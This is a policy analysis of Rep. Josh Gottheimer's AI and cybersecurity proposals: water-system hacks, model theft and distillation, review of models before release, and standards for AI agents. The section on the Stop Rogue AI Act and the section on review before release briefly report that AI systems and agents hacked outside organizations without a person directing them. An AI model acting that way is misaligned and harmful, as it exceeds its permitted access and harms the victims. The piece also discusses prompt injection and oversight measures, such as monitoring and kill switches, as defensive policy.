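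He was also too quick to assign blame. "Let's be straight about who led this," he said, before citing the public reports that pointed to Iran. He had reason to suspect Iran. In April, the FBI, CISA, the NSA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had warned that Iranian-affiliated hackers were exploiting internet-connected controllers in several American industries (EPA, *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). But a memo sent to water utilities after the Minnesota attacks mentioned Iran without giving direct evidence that it was responsible (DiMolfetta, *CISA urges water utilities to take exposed systems down after Minnesota hacks*, 2026). ABC's sources called Iran the prime suspect, but said officials were also considering whether another state had copied its methods. When Gottheimer spoke, officials had not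 said who was behind the attacks, News 12 reported. A few sentences later he said that the attacker was "potentially" an enemy state, which was as much as the public evidence supported.

He told reporters that day that "with AI, it's become easier for them to do what they do." But he also said the hackers found pumps and treatment equipment connected directly to the internet, logged in and locked out the operators. ABC's sources described a flaw in widely used utility software, for which a fix was available. Neither method requires AI. The strongest hint that AI was involved is Sabin's report that the type of device in the August 19 warning had played a key role in the water attacks. That makes this plausible, but the NSA did not identify any utility that hackers had broken into with AI-written scripts when it announced the warning.

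### The AI Cyber Defense Act

Gottheimer introduced the AI Cyber Defense Act on September 21, 2026, with two Republican and two Democratic cosponsors. According to *After water attacks, Capitol Hill offers its own proposal* (Starks, 2026), the Department of Homeland Security would buy access to AI models and, through CISA, let critical infrastructure operators use them for free to find and fix weaknesses in their systems. The department would also give them technical help. Any owner or operator of critical infrastructure could apply, and nonprofit, publicly owned, rural and small organizations would get priority. The bill would authorize $100 million from 2027 to 2031, after which the program would end. Congress would have to appropriate the money separately.

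The funding is far too small to provide the free access that Gottheimer had promised infrastructure operators in August. If $100 million is the five-year total, the program would have $20 million a year. The country has 152,000 public water systems, according to CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps*. Dividing the money equally among them would give each about $132 a year and leave nothing for power companies, hospitals or ports. Even if CISA spent everything on New Jersey's roughly 600 community water systems, each would get only about $33,000 a year. Most applicants would get nothing, so the priority rules would largely decide who benefits.

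The bill addresses a real difficulty. Proctor pointed out that most users of industrial controllers don't know theirs are exposed, because an outside vendor connected them. An AI model that examined a town's network might find the exposed controllers, and Gottheimer is right that many towns cannot afford such a search.

Finding a weakness doesn't fix it, though. The NSA advised operators to install security patches, disconnect controllers from the internet where possible, control access and watch for suspicious activity. None of these steps requires a frontier model. Gottheimer cited a CISA finding that more than 80% of the critical vulnerabilities in water systems included software flaws discovered before 2017. A utility that has left a flaw open for nine years probably lacks the staff or money to close it, and a longer list of flaws won't help much. *The US needs a real plan to defend its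 water systems* (2026), by Franklin Kramer, Robert Butler and Melanie Teplinsky, called for hands-on help for smaller systems.

The technical help in Gottheimer's bill could meet some of that need, but it would come from CISA, which by his figures has lost almost a third of its workforce since President Trump took office and faces another $700 million in cuts. In August he announced a companion bill, the Securing Our Critical Infrastructure Act, to create a CISA service that would warn small and medium-sized water and electric utilities of active threats and help them respond. For a town with no security staff, having someone to call may be more useful than access to a model, though this service would depend on the same reduced workforce.

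The Trump administration has its own pilot in Texas, run by the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House's cybersecurity office. Companies volunteer AI and security services to water utilities there, and critics complain that the pilot has no significant budget. It can start without an act of Congress, but its scale depends on what the companies donate. Gottheimer's program would pay for the models and also cover other kinds of infrastructure, if Congress funded it.

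Both programs are voluntary for utilities. Under President Biden, the EPA tried to require basic cybersecurity measures from water utilities, but it withdrew the policy after states and industry groups challenged it in court, as Sabin recounted. That defeat makes offering help politically easier than imposing requirements, but utilities can still ignore the problem.

Gottheimer introduced his bill late in a Congress that ends in early January 2027. If it hasn't passed by then, it will have to be reintroduced in the next Congress, when Democrats will control both chambers. Starks (2026) reported in *What Democratic control of Congress means for cybersecurity* that the leaders of the homeland security committees were already preparing their agendas in November, and expected close scrutiny of the cuts at CISA.

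### The STOP HATE Act and foreign propaganda

Gottheimer warned about foreign propaganda before he warned about AI. In November 2023, after the Hamas attack on Israel, he said that Russia, China and Iran were using social media, and "especially" TikTok, "as a tool of terror, propaganda, and disinformation." His office's *Gottheimer, Bacon Introduce Bipartisan STOP HATE Act to Combat Terrorist Propaganda* (2023), the source of the quotation, contains no reference to AI, and neither do his remarks to JNS for *Congress targets TikTok to counter social-media propaganda against Israel*. According to his office's account of the March 2026 threats hearing, he asked about foreign influence operations without raising AI.

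His wording shifted between the two 2023 statements. In his office's release, he said that China could use TikTok to control what a generation of children sees. He told JNS that Russia, Iran and China could all do this through social media. The claim about China at least rests on ByteDance's ownership of the app. Russia and Iran can post on American platforms, run fake accounts and pay influencers, but that doesn't let them control anyone's feed.

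The STOP HATE Act, which he wrote with Don Bacon, addresses a narrower problem than the one he described. Social media companies would have to report on violations of their terms of service, how they deal with content from terrorist groups on US government lists, and how they judge whether such content breaks their rules. A company that failed to comply would face a fine of $5 million a day. The Director of National Intelligence would also report on terrorists' use of social media. The reports would provide a good deal of information about Hamas, but little about a covert Russian or Chinese campaign, because those governments are not on the terrorist lists. The bill also doesn't distinguish between posts written by people and posts written by AI.

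The free-speech objection to such a law is that the government would be pressing companies over speech it dislikes. Although the bill would not order companies to delete anything, a company that has to defend its decisions publicly under threat of enormous fines might remove lawful posts to be safe, including news footage or arguments about the war in Gaza.

Supporters said the bill was about disclosure. Jonathan Greenblatt, head of the Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, told JNS that it would help hold companies accountable for enforcing "their own policies." That defense is reasonable based on the bill's text, since the companies would still write the rules. Bacon weakened it by citing students' open support for Hamas as a reason to act. Americans have a right to hold that opinion, however repellent, and a sponsor who wants to change it gives critics grounds to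 suspect that the bill has aims beyond disclosure.

### AI-made disinformation and the 2024 election

By May 2024, intelligence and security chiefs had also warned the Senate Intelligence Committee that foreign adversaries would use AI to spread disinformation before that year's election (Klepper and Tucker, 2024, *Senators grill top U.S. intelligence officials about how they'll stop AI-armed adversaries*). Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, called Russia "the most active foreign threat to our elections," and she and her colleagues also named China and Iran. Senator Marco Rubio asked who would tell the public that a video of a candidate was fake. Haines said she could, but that state or local authorities would sometimes be the better choice.

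Three months after the election, the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, published *An Agenda to Strengthen U.S. Democracy in the Age of AI* (Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues, 2025). It described how foreign adversaries had built copycat news sites and filled them with fake stories that appeared to be AI-generated. The officials had been right that AI would be used, but the worst predictions had not come true, and AI did not appear to have "radically transformed" the operations of the campaigns and foreign governments that tried it. Panditharatne, Norden and colleagues noted that other uses might come to light later, and they expected AI to become much more common in attacks on elections over the next few years.

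None of this measures how many voters changed their minds. A count of operations mostly reflects the number that investigators have found, so it can rise because they are looking harder. AI also makes it easy to produce another hundred articles or fake accounts, whether or not anyone reads them.

Audience figures are more informative but still limited. Gottheimer's office cited a TikTok video that spread conspiracy theories about the Hamas attacks and was seen by more than 300,000 users. The figure doesn't show how many of those viewers were American, how many believed the video or how many already believed the theories. His office also gave no evidence that a foreign government had made or promoted the video. To measure persuasion, researchers would have to compare the views of people who saw such a video with those of similar people who did not, ideally before and after.

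## Safeguards for advanced AI: what model tests and company disclosures show

Gottheimer wants the government to help protect American AI models from theft, review dangerous models before their release, and set standards for AI agents. Congress has passed a weaker version of his proposal on theft. He has called for mandatory review before release but does not appear to have introduced a bill that would require it, and his bill on agents would make its standards voluntary for most companies. AI companies' disclosures about their own models justify his concern, but it is much less clear whether his remedies would work.

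### Distillation and theft

In June 2025, Rep. Josh Gottheimer's office accused DeepSeek of using "illegal distillation techniques" on American models. To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, records the answers and trains a second model to give similar ones. The second model picks up some of the first one's abilities, even if the developer can't see the first one's code or weights. AI companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but the complaint is that DeepSeek used other companies' models without permission.

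Stealing a model's weights is different from distillation and usually worse, because the thief gets the whole model, can run it where its owner can't see, and can train away its safeguards. Theft normally takes a break-in or a disloyal employee, whereas anyone with enough accounts can try distillation.

The evidence against DeepSeek comes mainly from its American competitors. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of distillation that it linked to DeepSeek. In February 2026, well after Gottheimer's release, Anthropic accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect answers from its models. OpenAI and Anthropic are well placed to know because they hold their own usage records, but outsiders can't inspect them. Even if the accusations are right, they don't show how much of DeepSeek's performance came from copied answers rather than its own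 engineering.

"Illegal" is harder to defend than "unauthorized." The release doesn't name a law that DeepSeek broke. OpenAI's terms of use forbid customers from training competing models on its outputs, but breaking a contract is not in itself a crime. Copyright law doesn't apply neatly either, since American law protects human authorship and a model generated the answers. A company would have a stronger case against a customer who lied about its identity or got around technical barriers, because that could violate laws on fraud and computer misuse.

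### What the NSA playbook could prevent

That month, Gottheimer cosponsored the *Advanced AI Security Readiness Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025), which would have required the NSA's AI Security Center to write an "AI Security Playbook." The center would identify weak points in data centers and at AI developers, determine which components would help a thief most, and set out ways to detect and stop attacks. The playbook would cover models that could pose a grave national security threat in the wrong hands, such as those that match human experts at hacking or biological weapons work, or that can improve themselves.

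One part of the bill would have required the NSA to say what levels of security, if any, would need substantial government involvement in developing the most advanced AI systems. The NSA would also have had to describe a hypothetical project to build such systems inside a highly secure government environment, with vetted staff and protected model weights. Under the bill, this analysis would not have authorized any regulation.

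Most of this advice would help companies protect their model weights from theft, but the bill wouldn't have required them to follow it. Vetting employees, limiting access to the weights and watching for intruders are ordinary counterintelligence work, and the NSA knows a good deal about how foreign spies operate.

The bill's definition of "technology theft" also included the unauthorized replication of models through "exploitation of public interfaces," which could cover distillation. Security against break-ins doesn't prevent distillation, which uses the answers a model gives its users. A company can check customers' identities, limit how much they use and look for suspicious patterns of questions, and the NSA could warn it about front companies. These steps would make distillation slower and more expensive, but they can't rule it out while the company sells access to the model, because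 every useful answer is also possible training data.

Congress put a shorter version into the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), as section 6601. In November 2025, the House intelligence committee's bill, the *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), still had a section called "AI security playbook". The Senate version, the *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025), asks for "guidance", the word used in the final law. FedScoop reported that Todd Young, an Indiana Republican, and Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, had introduced the Senate bill.

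| Subject | Gottheimer's bill | Section 6601 |
|---|---|---|
| What the NSA writes | A playbook | Security guidance |
| Who the thieves are | States and other well-resourced groups | States only |
| What the NSA studies | Weak points, valuable components, defenses | The same, plus sabotage and the supply chain |
| Meaning of "theft" | Includes exploiting public interfaces | No definition |
| Government's role in building advanced AI | Analysis required | Not mentioned |
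| Work with AI developers | Required | Optional |
| Deadlines | Reports to Congress after 90 and 270 days | None |
| Public version | Required | Not guaranteed |

The law keeps the bill's core, and its additions on sabotage are useful, since a spy might rather corrupt a model than copy it. The lack of deadlines matters more for Gottheimer's oversight. His bill would have let him complain after 90 days that a report was late, but the law lets the NSA choose when to issue the required guidance and whether to classify it. The NSA can also decide whether distillation counts as theft.

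Even so, this is one of the few AI safeguards he has backed that became law. Kraus (2026) observed in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling* that most federal AI legislation enacted since late 2022 has come through the annual defense bill.

### Should review before release be compulsory?

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 asked leading developers to submit their most capable models for government cybersecurity tests before release (Insurance Journal, 2026). A Bloomberg Government commentary, *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), gave the review period as 30 days. Rep. Josh Gottheimer thought the order "lacks real teeth" and wanted developers to share dangerous models before release with "relevant critical infrastructure entities" as well as the government. His office quoted him as saying the process "can't be bureaucratic"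 but "shouldn't be optional."

Gottheimer's argument has three premises: some models are dangerous enough to need special handling, early access would let defenders prepare, and some developers won't cooperate unless the law makes them.

The first premise is sound for hacking. Gottheimer cited Mythos because of Anthropic's account of the model, and companies have since disclosed real intrusions by their models. He offered no comparable evidence in his statement about new bioweapons. The order's tests, as Insurance Journal described them, are about cybersecurity, so a developer could cooperate fully without the government learning much about biological risks.

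Early access would probably help a large bank or software company, which can use the model to find and fix flaws in its own systems. It would help less at small utilities that lack the staff to install patches.

The Mythos case gives mixed support to his third premise. Gottheimer said that "good actors" had worked quickly with the government after the Mythos announcement, which is an example of voluntary cooperation succeeding. He argued, reasonably, that the country can't count on every developer to do the same, but he didn't name an American company that had refused. A foreign developer that publishes its model's weights abroad could also ignore an American sharing rule, unless Congress found a way to restrict the model's use or distribution.

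On June 12, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, published by Lawfare in October 2026, describes both episodes. Gottheimer was right that the order was voluntary, but a company deciding whether to cooperate now has to consider how else the government might apply pressure.

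Both sides can cite these episodes. Supporters of a law can say that Congress should set clear rules for a power the government already uses, including what triggers a review, how long it lasts and how a company can appeal. Opponents can say that an administration willing to pull a product on short notice would use a permanent review power to punish companies it disliked. This seems the most serious objection to compulsory review.

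The others depend on the details. Delay keeps the new model from users, including defenders who want it, though a firm deadline would limit the wait. Sharing a model also creates more chances for a leak. Chinese hackers have already stolen federal personnel files, and Gottheimer's proposal would extend access to infrastructure companies. Letting testers use a model on the developer's servers is much safer than handing over its weights, but he hasn't said which he means. Review could also favor rich companies that can afford lawyers and long waits, so an exemption for small developers would be sensible, as long as it didn't cover those with dangerous models.

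A rule for models that "exhibit dangerous capabilities" also depends on who checks for those capabilities. Careless developers may not look hard enough, but the government would need access to models that may turn out to be harmless. Gottheimer asked for sharing, not for the power to approve models. He hasn't said what officials could do if they found a serious danger and the company wanted to release the model anyway.

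Other members of Congress have gone further than Gottheimer in drafting legislation. In July, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, proposed a package that would impose the first federal mandate for access to frontier models before release, according to King & Spalding's *From voluntary engagement to mandatory access* (2026). In September, Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Gottheimer promised in June to work on legislation with his colleagues, but the AI bills he has announced since then deal with other problems.

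### The Great American AI Act and state laws

Gottheimer and his co-chairs rejected the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and Trahan, two days after criticizing the White House for having no compulsory rules. The draft's main mandatory requirements would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These developers would have to publish risk assessments and hire licensed private auditors certified by the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to Cybersecurity Dive. The draft would also protect whistleblowers, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* gave the penalty as $1 million per violation and reported that industry objected to the audits and mandatory data sharing.

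The draft still fell short of what Gottheimer had demanded. IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* noted that the draft relied on private audits after training and gave no federal agency a veto over release. This would be a good reason for him to oppose the draft, but the co-chairs didn't cite it. In the text that the House Commission on AI released, they wrote that many of the groups they had consulted thought the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue." Beecher Local's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception* (2026) reported that Lieu later complained of "a lot of issues it does not cover" and said the commission would propose its own framework by the end of the year.

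State laws were probably part of the dispute. DLA Piper described a three-year federal override of state laws on the development of AI models. Tech companies want a single national standard, and the Information Technology Industry Council, which represents major firms, praised the draft for that reason. Demand Progress' coalition letter, *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), conceded that some provisions were worthwhile but argued that Congress could pass them on their own merits.

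In March, Gottheimer complained that a White House framework "broadly blocks state AI laws" while lacking important consumer protections, according to his office's *Gottheimer Statement on White House AI Framework* (2026). That put him at odds with technology companies whose stock he owns. But he objected to a broad override paired with weak federal rules, so he could still accept an override if the federal rules were strong enough. He would face that choice with the Senate negotiators' draft, which combines the power to block models with an override of state laws.

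National security is a decent argument for federal rules, because a state has no NSA and can't run classified tests. But Congress doesn't have to cancel state laws before it has something better to replace them, and it has been slow. Obernolte and Trahan turned part of their draft into the FRONTIER Act. They introduced it on July 23 with two more members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Obernolte's office that did not name Gottheimer among the sponsors. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) listed the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

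### The Stop Rogue AI Act

Rep. Josh Gottheimer's bill on AI agents followed incidents in which AI systems hacked outside organizations without a person directing them. Axios reported that he and Lawler were introducing the bill on a Thursday, but his office gave the date as Wednesday, September 9.

NIST's standards would cover four tasks:

- **Inventory:** An organization would keep a continuous list of every agent on its systems, including those that arrived inside a supplier's software.
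- **Identity:** It would verify who built and who operates each agent, without relying only on the vendor's word.
- **Monitoring:** It would watch agents as they work for data theft, for actions beyond their approved limits, and for prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads.
- **Access:** It would be able to allow, refuse or revoke an agent's access at any time.

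The order matters because a company can't revoke an agent's access before finding the agent. Axios added that the standards should cover tamper-proof logs of what agents do, which would help investigators after an incident.

According to Gottheimer's office, federal agencies and contractors would have to build these safeguards into how they buy and use agents. Government purchasing can spread even a voluntary standard, since a software company that adds verified identities for a federal customer may sell the same product to a hospital. But NIST would have a year for the work, and agents could change a lot in that time.

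Voluntary adoption is a particular problem for identity. A network can turn away unidentified agents if most legitimate agents carry a verified identity, but if only a few do, this would block a lot of useful traffic, so network owners will let unidentified agents in. An attacker has no reason to register an agent honestly.

Gottheimer's bill also fits poorly with the incidents that prompted it. A victim's inventory of its own agents would not include one that broke in from outside, although better monitoring might catch it. Stopping such an agent at its source requires control over the developer running it. Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, targeted developers in their AI Kill Switch Act. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) reported that the act would let the Department of Homeland Security order top companies to shut down or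 slow dangerous models, and would require those companies to report incidents and build the means to comply. Gottheimer's bill is better suited to the more common case of an employee or vendor who installs an agent that nobody monitors.

Some of the bill's supporters have a commercial interest in its details. Infoblox, which sells services for managing internet domain names, praised the bill for favoring standards built on the domain name system. GoDaddy, which sells domain names, also backs it. Their advice may be technically good, but NIST should hear from companies with competing approaches before choosing an approach.

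### Beating China and pacing AI

Gottheimer has kept trying to slow China's AI industry. His bill with Moolenaar on rented chips, the *Cloud Security Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), was introduced as H.R. 9546 on June 30, four days after they announced it.

The bill is meant to help cloud companies flag suspicious behavior and report misuse, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). This could expose customers hiding behind front companies. It would do little about cloud providers in other countries, and a provider that is allowed but not required to report a customer has a financial reason not to. Kraus also pointed out that the Trump administration has been working to approve sales of high-performance AI chips to China. Buying more of those chips would reduce China's need to rent them.

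On August 4, Gottheimer endorsed "Pacing the Frontier," a letter signed by more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies. The signatories want the government to support an international effort to develop tools for managing the rate of automated AI development, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors. Gottheimer also called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road," especially for national security, critical infrastructure and biosecurity (*Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026).

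The letter, as Gottheimer described it, asks for the tools to manage the pace of AI development and doesn't ask American companies to slow down now. It therefore doesn't necessarily conflict with his promise in June that "we can beat China," even though a country that slows down may lose its lead. Some of those tools would also be useful in a race. For example, a bill by the California Democrat George Whitesides would have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation track how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves, according to his office. Officials need that information whether they want to speed up or slow down.

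His security bills are also more consistent with the letter than they might seem. An American slowdown would give China time to catch up if it could steal an American model's weights. Protecting the weights and limiting China's access to chips would make a slowdown less risky, and might give Beijing a reason to negotiate.

An international agreement to slow AI development would need China's participation, but Gottheimer says the Chinese government steals American technology and can't be trusted with Americans' data. The agreement would therefore need a way to check what Chinese companies do in their data centers, and China would surely demand the same access to American ones. Gottheimer hasn't said whether he would accept that, or whether he would want American companies to slow down if China refused.
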